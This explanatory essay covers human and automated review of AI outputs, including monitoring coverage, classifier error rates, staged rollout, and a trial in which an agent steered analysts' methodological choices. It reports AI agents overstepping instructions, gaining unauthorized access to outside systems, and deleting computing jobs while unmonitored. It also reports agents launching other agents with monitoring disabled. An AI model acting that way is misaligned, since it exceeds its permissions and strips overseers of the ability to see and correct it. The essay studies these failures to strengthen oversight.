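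A second automated stage can remove many of the false flags, but it also drops some correct ones. In an early version of auto mode, Anthropic found that the first stage, a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The second stage, which reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged, cut false flags to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

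Another option is to rank the flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding people who misuse Anthropic's Claude models. After each response, a short instruction prompts the model to assess the conversation, including the kind of harm it may involve and how urgently a person should review it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which may also make errors. A 1% rate would also mean about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, so it makes sense to give reviewers a priority score with each flag.

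### How 100,000 flags become 50 human reviews

Anthropic monitors its internal agents in a similar way. On its most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Pistillo and colleagues compiled these figures from the company's August 2026 risk report and another of its publications.

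Whether 50 transcripts a week are enough depends on what the AI steps discard. If one flag in a thousand were a real problem, there would be 100 a week, twice the number of transcripts people read. If nearly all the flags are trivial, 50 may be enough. Anthropic acknowledged in the risk report that it had not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review steps, so there is no published answer.

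The number also looks more like a limit on staff time than the result of a threshold, though Anthropic may have chosen it some other way. Under the p × d × L rule, people should review more cases when agents misbehave more. If a team always reads about 50 transcripts, a case has to look worse to be reviewed in a week with a lot of misbehavior than in a quiet one.

Monitors can also flag only what they examine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the coverage rates from Anthropic's report. One monitor checked all the extended reasoning output from common agent software. Another checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic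 sampled at 0.2%, where even a perfect monitor would examine only one case in 500. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Loosening review in stages

A new system has no error record, so nobody yet knows whether its cases fall above or below the threshold. One solution is to review everything at first and cut back as evidence accumulates. Shahid and colleagues support this with shadow, trial and production modes, which let a team evaluate a new agent before its outputs affect anyone.

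Utah's acne-prescription pilot with Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, follows a similar progression with real patients, loosening after the 100th patient and again after the 500th. According to Bruce, the AI system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. The short list keeps L low for most patients, while the early stages let Utah and the company estimate p.

That estimate is fairly rough. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one error. If they find none in 500, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the limits are about 5% and 1%.

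An error rate of 1% may be tolerable if an error only means that a patient gets an ineffective cream. But some topical acne drugs, such as tazarotene, are unsafe in pregnancy. If the list includes one, the first 500 patients may include very few for whom that matters, and a low average error rate could hide a much higher rate among them. The company could keep full review for that group after relaxing it for everyone else.

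The published stages depend on the number of patients. A full specification would also need to define how many errors would stop the next stage from starting and what would bring back the earlier review. A new version of the AI model should probably restart the count, since the first 500 prescriptions are evidence about the old version. Claude Code's auto mode tightens control again by returning to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

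### The errors that never reach a person

The main objection to selective review is that if the filter misses an error, no reviewer can catch it, however carefully they check the flagged cases. People who review every case, even badly, still catch some of these errors. And because nobody sees the errors the filter misses, it can look better than it is.

Supporters can reply that missed errors matter only to the extent that a person would have caught them. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers had blocked six of those 116. Having the testers review what auto mode let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reply is strong where people approve prompts with little attention, but weak where a careful expert has time to look. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions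 themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Some of the worst misses happen because a case never enters the filter. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic later explained that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which models also turned out to have internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

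The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging of flags on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, so nothing from about 133 million exchanges could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later ran an AI classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and according to ai.rud.is, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The blog also describes an agent outside all monitoring that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. People learned of it only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring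 record.

The usual answer is to have people review a random sample of the cases that the filter didn't flag. This works well when errors are reasonably common. Suppose a team has stopped reviewing a class of refunds because it estimates that 0.2% of them are wrong. If reviewers check a random 1,000 and catch 60% of errors, they should find about one. If they find ten, the true rate is probably nearer 1.7%. That is well above the 0.5% at which review pays for itself, so the team should start sending these refunds to a person again.

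Random sampling is much less useful for rare problems. In the example of one million sessions, the monitor missed ten real problems among almost 999,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the team would have to review about 260,000 sessions, which would cost nearly $4 million. Finding no problems in a sample of 1,000 would show only that the monitor was probably missing fewer than 3,000 per million, which is too weak an assurance if a single missed problem could be a disaster.

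A team can improve its odds of finding faults the monitor missed by sampling more heavily from cases it almost flagged, then adjusting for the heavier sampling when estimating the overall rate. It can also have a stronger AI model read a much larger sample and pass suspicious cases to people, although Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. For the rarest and most serious faults, a team would have to seed known errors instead.

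Sampling is far better at finding gaps in coverage. The reviewer can check whether the filter ran on each sampled case, as well as whether the output was wrong. A reviewer could have discovered that the filters were off from any one of the 133 million contractor exchanges. But the sample has to come from a complete list of what the AI systems did. A sample from the monitor's own records would have left out the agent that deleted the jobs.

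## The view that reviewers should judge before they see the AI's answer

A good packet and a good filter help only if the reviewer catches errors (d in the rule for selective review). People who want reviewers to judge first think d depends largely on whether reviewers form their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer. Once reviewers have read that answer, they can't find out what they would have concluded without it. They may still catch a mistake, but their agreement is no longer an independent check, because the AI's answer helped to produce it.

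### Why the order matters

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the underlying effect, anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their own judgment toward it. Professional experience may not help much. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents property listings with altered prices. The listed prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it. The same article reports that among 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people are too few to say much about experts in general, but the result suggests that a tool can make a good reviewer worse.

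A simple example shows what an independent answer is worth. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer working alone would get 20% wrong, and those mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the reviewer answers every question before seeing the AI's answers, the two compare like this:

| | AI right (950) | AI wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees with the AI | 760 | 10 |
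| Reviewer disagrees | 190 | 40 |

When the two agree, the answer is wrong in only 10 of 770 cases, or 1.3%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. The other 40 of the AI's 50 errors show up as disagreements, which someone can then investigate. If the reviewer instead sees the AI's answers first and accepts half of those they would otherwise have disputed, disagreements fall from 230 to 115, and 30 of the 50 errors go undetected instead of 10.

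The example somewhat overstates how well the design works, because cases that are hard for the reviewer tend to be hard for the AI too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists wrongly treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent. If a radiologist and an AI have looked at the same X-ray, a shadow that misleads one can mislead the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

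### Four ways to hold back the answer

The strictest design makes reviewers record an answer before the software reveals the AI's. Similarly, in many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each scan separately, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. For an AI handoff, the strictest design requires splitting the review packet in two. In the refund example, the payments engineer would get the task and the code first, and the agent's recommendation only after recording a decision.

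A milder design delays the AI's answer for a fixed time. This gives the reviewer time to think but doesn't require a judgment, so the reviewer may use the delay for something else.

The software can also hide the answer until the reviewer asks for it. This suits reviewers who want help with the difficult cases. But reviewers in a hurry will ask immediately, and those who are confident in a wrong judgment may never ask.

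In the fourth design, the AI presents the best case for each option instead of recommending one. This is useful when several answers are defensible, and it doesn't require the reviewer to have an opinion beforehand. But the AI still chooses the options and writes all the arguments. It may argue better for the option it would have recommended, and any option it overlooked won't appear.

### The Anthropic trial

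The most detailed recent evidence comes from a randomized trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to examine the assumption that the agent does the work but the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out what caused what, spent about an hour on a task with Claude Code. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative had offered its members a subsidized advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The threshold for extending it was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to define it and settle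 three other questions of method, and each of these four choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It couldn't falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). A Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each decision:

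| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrollment, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

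Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper's main estimate is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the other one. That difference is 72 percentage points (roughly 86% minus 14%), with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favored extending or ending the service, and this preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favored extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favored ending it. The registered estimate of this effect, 17 points, could be due to chance (p = 0.069). An estimate of whether the agent led people to recommend against their own results was also inconclusive, at 23 points (p = 0.110). The researchers think the analysts had little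 left to decide by then, because their estimate was either above or below the board's threshold.

But the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence at an average of 71 out of 100, and the others at 73. Most analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, and few mentioned the agent, which makes written justifications harder to interpret. Experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably change the agent's influence,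 according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The trial measures influence rather than error, because both options were defensible. An analyst who followed the agent may have been saving effort on a choice that seemed close. The analysts also knew the methods but not the subject, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent had instructions to take a side, which is the most obvious limitation, but an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many teams rely on the same agent, their analyses may agree because of its tendencies, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

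Supporters of judging first can point out that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. Many of the analysts probably hadn't formed an opinion before they saw the agent's preference.

### The analysts who worked without the agent

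Of the 61 analysts Anthropic had recruited, 11 chose not to use the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found serious errors in the work of six of the 11, compared with three of the 50.

The difference in errors is too large to plausibly be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how much the agent helped. The researchers used coin flips to set the agent's preferences, but people chose whether to use it. Those who turned it down may have been weaker programmers or less interested in the task, and might have made more errors even with the agent. They may just as easily have been confident experts whom the agent would have helped even more. To measure how much the agent helped, the researchers would have had to assign it at random.

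The comparison still counts against asking people to start alone, because it suggests that an unaided answer can be slow and wrong. But an analyst can choose between two measures of productivity without writing all the code alone, so a team could ask for that choice first and leave the programming to the agent.

### When people had already taken a side

Anchoring does not appear to be the whole problem, since it should have had little effect on analysts who already had an opinion. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed.

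新智元 describes an analyst who did nearly everything that judging first requires, spending more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before involving the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is often sensible, but in this trial a coin flip determined which argument the analyst heard. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have supported the analyst's original choice, and the analyst would very probably have kept it.

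The percentages are rough because there were only 38 cases, or 19 per group if they were split evenly. Analysts also kept 40% of their stated preferences after the agent disagreed. Stating a preference may have helped them resist, or people who state preferences early may already be harder to persuade. Either explanation fits the results, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who would commit first.

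### Would a recorded answer hold better?

Those analysts had only mentioned their preferences while working with the agent. A first answer entered in a form that other people can see might be harder to abandon. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people's wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgment went along with the wrong answers much less often. But an analyst choosing how to weight farms can't see the right answer the way someone comparing lines can.

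In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of an AI reviewer. They had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings from the start, while others had to enter provisional findings first. Those who entered their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Reviewers may well hold to their answer more firmly if they record it first, but this may also make them somewhat stubborn.

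That drawback is more serious if reviewers already give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions, which didn't improve their performance on average. They suggest that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the predictions properly with their own judgment, a hospital should usually give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help. Anthropic's analysts, by contrast, tended to give the AI too much weight. Perhaps an agent that argues for its answer in conversation is harder to ignore than a prediction next to an X-ray, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

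Even if reviewers abandon their first answers, recording them lets the organization see each switch and, where it later learns the right answer, count the switches from right to wrong. The organization can also make a rule for disagreements, such as requiring the reviewer to name a fact about the case that the first answer overlooked. That requirement might not have prevented many switches in Anthropic's trial, where the agent made honest arguments and could usually point to something real. A stronger rule would send the disagreement to a second person without revealing which answer came from the AI. The trial didn't test either rule.

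### Experiments that make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of the four designs before today's language models existed. The paper calls these designs cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. About 200 online participants decided which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click a button to see it.

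Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its review software by asking reviewers what they like could end up removing the feature that reduces overreliance.

The benefit also went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard about problems. The reviewers most inclined to approve the AI's output without checking it may improve the least. A mistake about carbohydrates had no consequences for anyone in the study, so professionals with real responsibility might respond differently.

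The closest test with a language model is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians. A customized version of GPT gave its diagnosis either before or after the clinician did, then wrote a comparison of the two diagnoses. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician went first, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

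This doesn't support the idea that judging first improves accuracy overall. But the AI alone scored 90%, so following it was usually a good policy, and average accuracy over all cases is a poor measure of how well judging first protects against the AI's mistakes. A better test would take the cases the AI got wrong and compare judging first with seeing the AI's answer first. Anthropic's trial doesn't provide this test, because its decisions had no wrong answers and nobody had to commit to a judgment before seeing the agent's output.

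### What judging first costs

How much time judging first adds depends mostly on whether the reviewer has to form an answer anyway. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, entering provisional findings didn't lengthen the task, presumably because a radiologist has to examine the X-ray in either case. Many insurance claims and refund requests are similar, with a few pages of evidence and a short answer.

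Longer work usually takes much less time to check than to produce. The payments engineer has half an hour to review the refund fix but might need a day to write one. No team would have the engineer write an independent version of every change, because that would mean doing the work twice.

Settling disagreements also takes time. In the earlier example, judging first leaves 230 disagreements, or about 19 hours of work at five minutes each. The AI is right in 190 of them. If the reviewer kept every first answer, the final results would contain 200 errors, four times as many as the AI would have made alone. Judging first therefore needs someone who can tell which answer is right, and it is least attractive where the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer.

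A team could save time by having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer only in the cases that a filter selects. But a flag reveals part of that answer, because a reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged a session also knows that it looked suspicious. The software can hide the monitor's reasons until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and it can mix in some unflagged cases so that reviewers can infer less from being sent a case.

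### When the reviewer has no answer to give

Some reviewers can't produce an answer alone. An engineer may have to approve code in an unfamiliar language, or a manager may have commissioned an analysis because nobody on the team knows the statistics. If the form requires a first answer, these reviewers will enter a guess. Comparing the guess with the AI's answer reveals very little, and defending the guess would be worse than having no first answer. In an emergency, even a qualified reviewer may not have time to answer first.

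Often the reviewer can commit to something smaller than a full judgment. Before opening the agent's packet, the payments engineer could spend five minutes listing what might go wrong with a fix for double refunds. If partial refunds are on that list, the engineer will look for them in the packet, even if the agent didn't mention them and the team's required checks don't cover them.

Finished work presents another difficulty because it already contains the agent's judgment calls. Someone who receives only the farm study's final estimate can form an opinion on whether to extend the service, but that opinion will depend on the agent's choice of measure and weighting. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore propose showing these decisions during the work. Agents could ask for the expert's view first, or present the best case for each option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests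 a standing instruction file that makes the agent point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

For the farm study, asking first would mean four short handoffs during the analysis, each requesting the analyst's choice before the agent gives its own. That seems manageable, but a long piece of agent work can contain hundreds of small choices. If the agent stopped for all of them, the analyst would soon be in the position of the Claude Code user approving a fiftieth prompt. Someone has to decide which choices the agent should stop for, and if the agent decides, it can settle an important question without anyone knowing there was a choice.

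## The view that case-by-case review cannot be relied on

A fuller packet, a better filter and a recorded first answer can all help a reviewer catch errors, but skeptics think this help usually isn't enough. In their view, people are poor at checking individual outputs from a system that is faster and often more accurate than they are, so an organization that relies on such checks will overestimate its own safety. They would put more effort into testing the system first and deciding whether to use it at all.

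### Green's survey of government policies

The most developed version of this argument concerns government. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

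Green's first objection is that research doesn't support any of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Freedom to disagree helps only if people disagree in the right cases. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release, and they were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Policies that require meaningful involvement tend to recommend explanations of the algorithm's output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

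Green also cites some contrary evidence. In an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff managed to override many of the algorithm's errors. Moreover, much of the research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Officials can't check a prediction when they make the decision, so they can only compare it with their own. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible for a risk score, but much less so for a code change, which an engineer can test.

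The second objection is that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

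Green thinks police should not use facial recognition at all, and good reviewers would make a ban harder to argue for. This objection therefore applies even if reviewers do their job well. The dispute is about what governments should do, so improving the handoff cannot settle it.

### What Green would require instead

Green doesn't propose removing people and letting algorithms run alone. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the person's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests:

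| | Little individual judgment needed | Much individual judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If the plan involves a person and an algorithm working together, the agency would have to show that the combination works. Researchers would test it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the written case and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't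 use without the council's approval.

The main change is that Green would presume human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. This seems reasonable for a welfare or sentencing algorithm that stays in use for years. It would be harder to apply to AI agents, because a company may replace the model several times before the experiments end.

### Who takes the blame

In 2020, news came out that Detroit police had arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A match from such a system could still be a useful lead, but only if nobody makes an arrest based on it. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose the system.

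*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The autopilot had worked correctly under the certification rules, which required only that it give the pilots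 a set amount of time to take over.

In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, who may have been watching a television show, was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

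Blame sometimes falls on the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. A reviewer who signs off on an AI's output is more exposed to blame, because the signature implies that they could have seen the problem.

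Elish's argument is about responsibility and doesn't show that review fails. Some of her evidence supports better handoffs. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, got it wrong and shut off the emergency pumps. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended, among other things, better design of what operators see.

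### Delegating the review to AI

Green and Elish wrote about systems in which a person reviews the output. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research argue that the leading AI companies are giving that role to AI as well. They describe agents taking over first the work, then its review, and finally decisions such as which experiments to run. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised.

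Human review is under pressure because it is slow. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Once the other steps are fast, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time, and a company that keeps those steps may fall behind one that removes them.

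Pistillo and colleagues give three reasons to expect the remaining human review to weaken. First, people increasingly see only what other AI systems have selected and summarized. Second, reviewers face so much work, arriving so fast, that they must either approve it without checking or pass the review to more AI. Third, the work is becoming more abstract. A person can check whether an agent ran an experiment correctly, but if agents also choose the research questions, people may no longer understand which goals the work serves or why.

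The volume argument is the strongest because it follows from the numbers. Supporters of selective review want AI to do the selecting, so that isn't necessarily a loss. The argument about abstraction is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that no company has published a test of its human reviewers comparable to those of its AI monitors, so the evidence doesn't show how good these reviewers were to begin with. They want tests with seeded errors, and they want companies to report how long people take to respond and which decisions only people may make.

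### Can automated review replace people?

Automated review is already common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the platform. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) cite industry claims that AI review agents can handle 80% of changes to open-source projects without human involvement, but note that there is little evidence on the quality of the agents' feedback.

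The case for automating the detection of dangerous behavior is fairly strong. Anthropic's auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal agents' sessions for five months. IT Brief reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, as well as others they hadn't. This suggests that the monitor works better than waiting for staff to notice problems. The miss rate is still unknown, because the comparison leaves out problems that neither the monitor nor an employee noticed.

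Automated reviewers also tend to fail together. A tired person misses some cases, but a wrong setting switched off Anthropic's filters for everyone on the affected contractor platforms, roughly 50,000 people according to The Next Web. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting these contractors, and many of the vendors screened them inadequately. An agent may also interfere with its own monitor. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

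### A million code reviews

The largest study of what happens when AI joins human reviewers is *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divided each project's history into three periods: before a large language model (LLM) began to comment on changes, from then until the first review by an AI agent, and from that review onward. An agent can also look up other parts of the code and run tools.

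They measured speed as the number of days from submission to decision, per thousand lines of code. For quality, they counted six "smells", or signs of a poor review process:

- the decision took more than two days
- the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes
- the change was longer than 500 lines
- reviewers asked for revisions more than three times
- the description was empty or lacked context
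- nobody except the author took part

The projects fell into three groups according to how they adopted AI:

| | Gradual adoption | Early, heavy use of LLMs | Little LLM use, then rapid use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Changes with LLM review, second period | 8% | 91% | 19% |
| Changes with agent review, third period | 36% | 93% | 76% |
| Days per thousand lines before AI | 8.5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
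| Difference in third period | 2.5 fewer | 0.1 fewer (not significant) | 4.5 fewer |
| Changes with at least one smell before AI | 83.8% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Difference in third period | +2.0 points (not significant) | +4.4 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |

Two groups became faster, but none improved on the measure of quality. The discussions suggest that reviews may have been faster because people checked less. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually did the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. Whether such a review is worse depends on how good the agent's inspection was, which the study didn't measure.

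The rise in smells is weak evidence of harm. It comes mainly from the rule about repeated reviewers, which was broken in 16% of changes reviewed only by people and an average of 53% of those involving agents. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on every change breaks this rule automatically. That matters if the AI keeps missing the same kinds of fault, but it doesn't show that more faults got through. More than 80% of changes had at least one smell before AI was used, so having one is a poor indicator of a bad review.

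The gain in speed may be overstated, because review time was measured per thousand lines and agents tended to review larger changes in both groups that became faster. A two-day review counts as four days per thousand lines if the change has 500 lines, but as two if it has 1,000. Still, reviews that agents started, or that involved several agents, were less likely to take more than two days in total, so the gain is probably at least partly real. The projects chose where to use AI, so Zhong and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the differences.

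### When weak review is worth having

One reply to the skeptics, based on the rule for selective review, is that even a weak check can pay for itself when errors are very expensive. If 0.2% of outputs are faulty and each fault costs $500,000, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the faults, as Anthropic's testers did, saves an average of $136 per case.

This works only if reviewers rarely overturn correct decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors reduce them to 400. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 new errors, bringing the total to 590, and the agency would have done better without them. Green's evidence about judges points to this danger. With code, a needless rejection usually only wastes time, so weak review is easier to defend.

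Weak review may make an algorithm safer than it would be alone and still be a bad reason to adopt it, because officials may have made fewer errors without the algorithm. If they used to make 300, even the improved figure of 400 is an increase.

A second reply is that an organization can give a person authority that its software doesn't have. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors that can block an agent generally stop one action at a time, so the agent can keep looking for a way around them. A person can end the whole run or withdraw the agent's access. Companies could give software these powers too, and may do so because people respond slowly. The better reason to reserve a decision for a person is that someone has to answer for it. But as Elish's cases show, holding the person responsible is fair only if they have enough information and time to decide differently.

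### A bad design or an impossible task

The third reply is that many of these failures come from poor handoffs. Anthropic's testers saw one permission prompt after another, and the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. Green accepts that better designs could help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that design can solve the basic problem, which is that organizations adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask those people to check it. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

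An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would mix outputs with known faults with sound ones and give them to two groups of qualified reviewers. One group would get the ordinary handoff. The other would get the best one available, with all the evidence they ask for, as much time as they want, and a chance to form their own judgment first. If the second group catches most of the faults and rejects few sound outputs, the problem is the ordinary handoff design. If even these reviewers can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones, a new form or a longer deadline won't help, and the organization needs a different safeguard.

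Review might also work, but only with more time per case than the organization can pay for at its current volume. Reviewers might need four hours per case, for example, when the organization can pay for only ten minutes. It would then have to send people fewer cases or use the system less.

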